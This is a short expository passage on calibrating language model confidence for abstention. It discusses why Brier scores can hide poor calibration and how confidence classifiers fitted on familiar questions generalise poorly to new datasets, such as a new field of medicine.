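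*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) separates three operations: learning a more informative score, calibrating it, and setting a threshold for releasing answers. A low Brier score can hide poor calibration, so a designer who wants to know what has improved has to measure calibration and ordering separately.

A correction curve also depends on the questions used to fit it. Damani and colleagues' confidence classifiers did well on familiar questions but had much larger errors on new datasets, and a curve fitted to the familiar questions would have changed their estimates little. The medical model would need a fresh check whenever its users started asking about a new field of medicine, and a new curve after each round of training.
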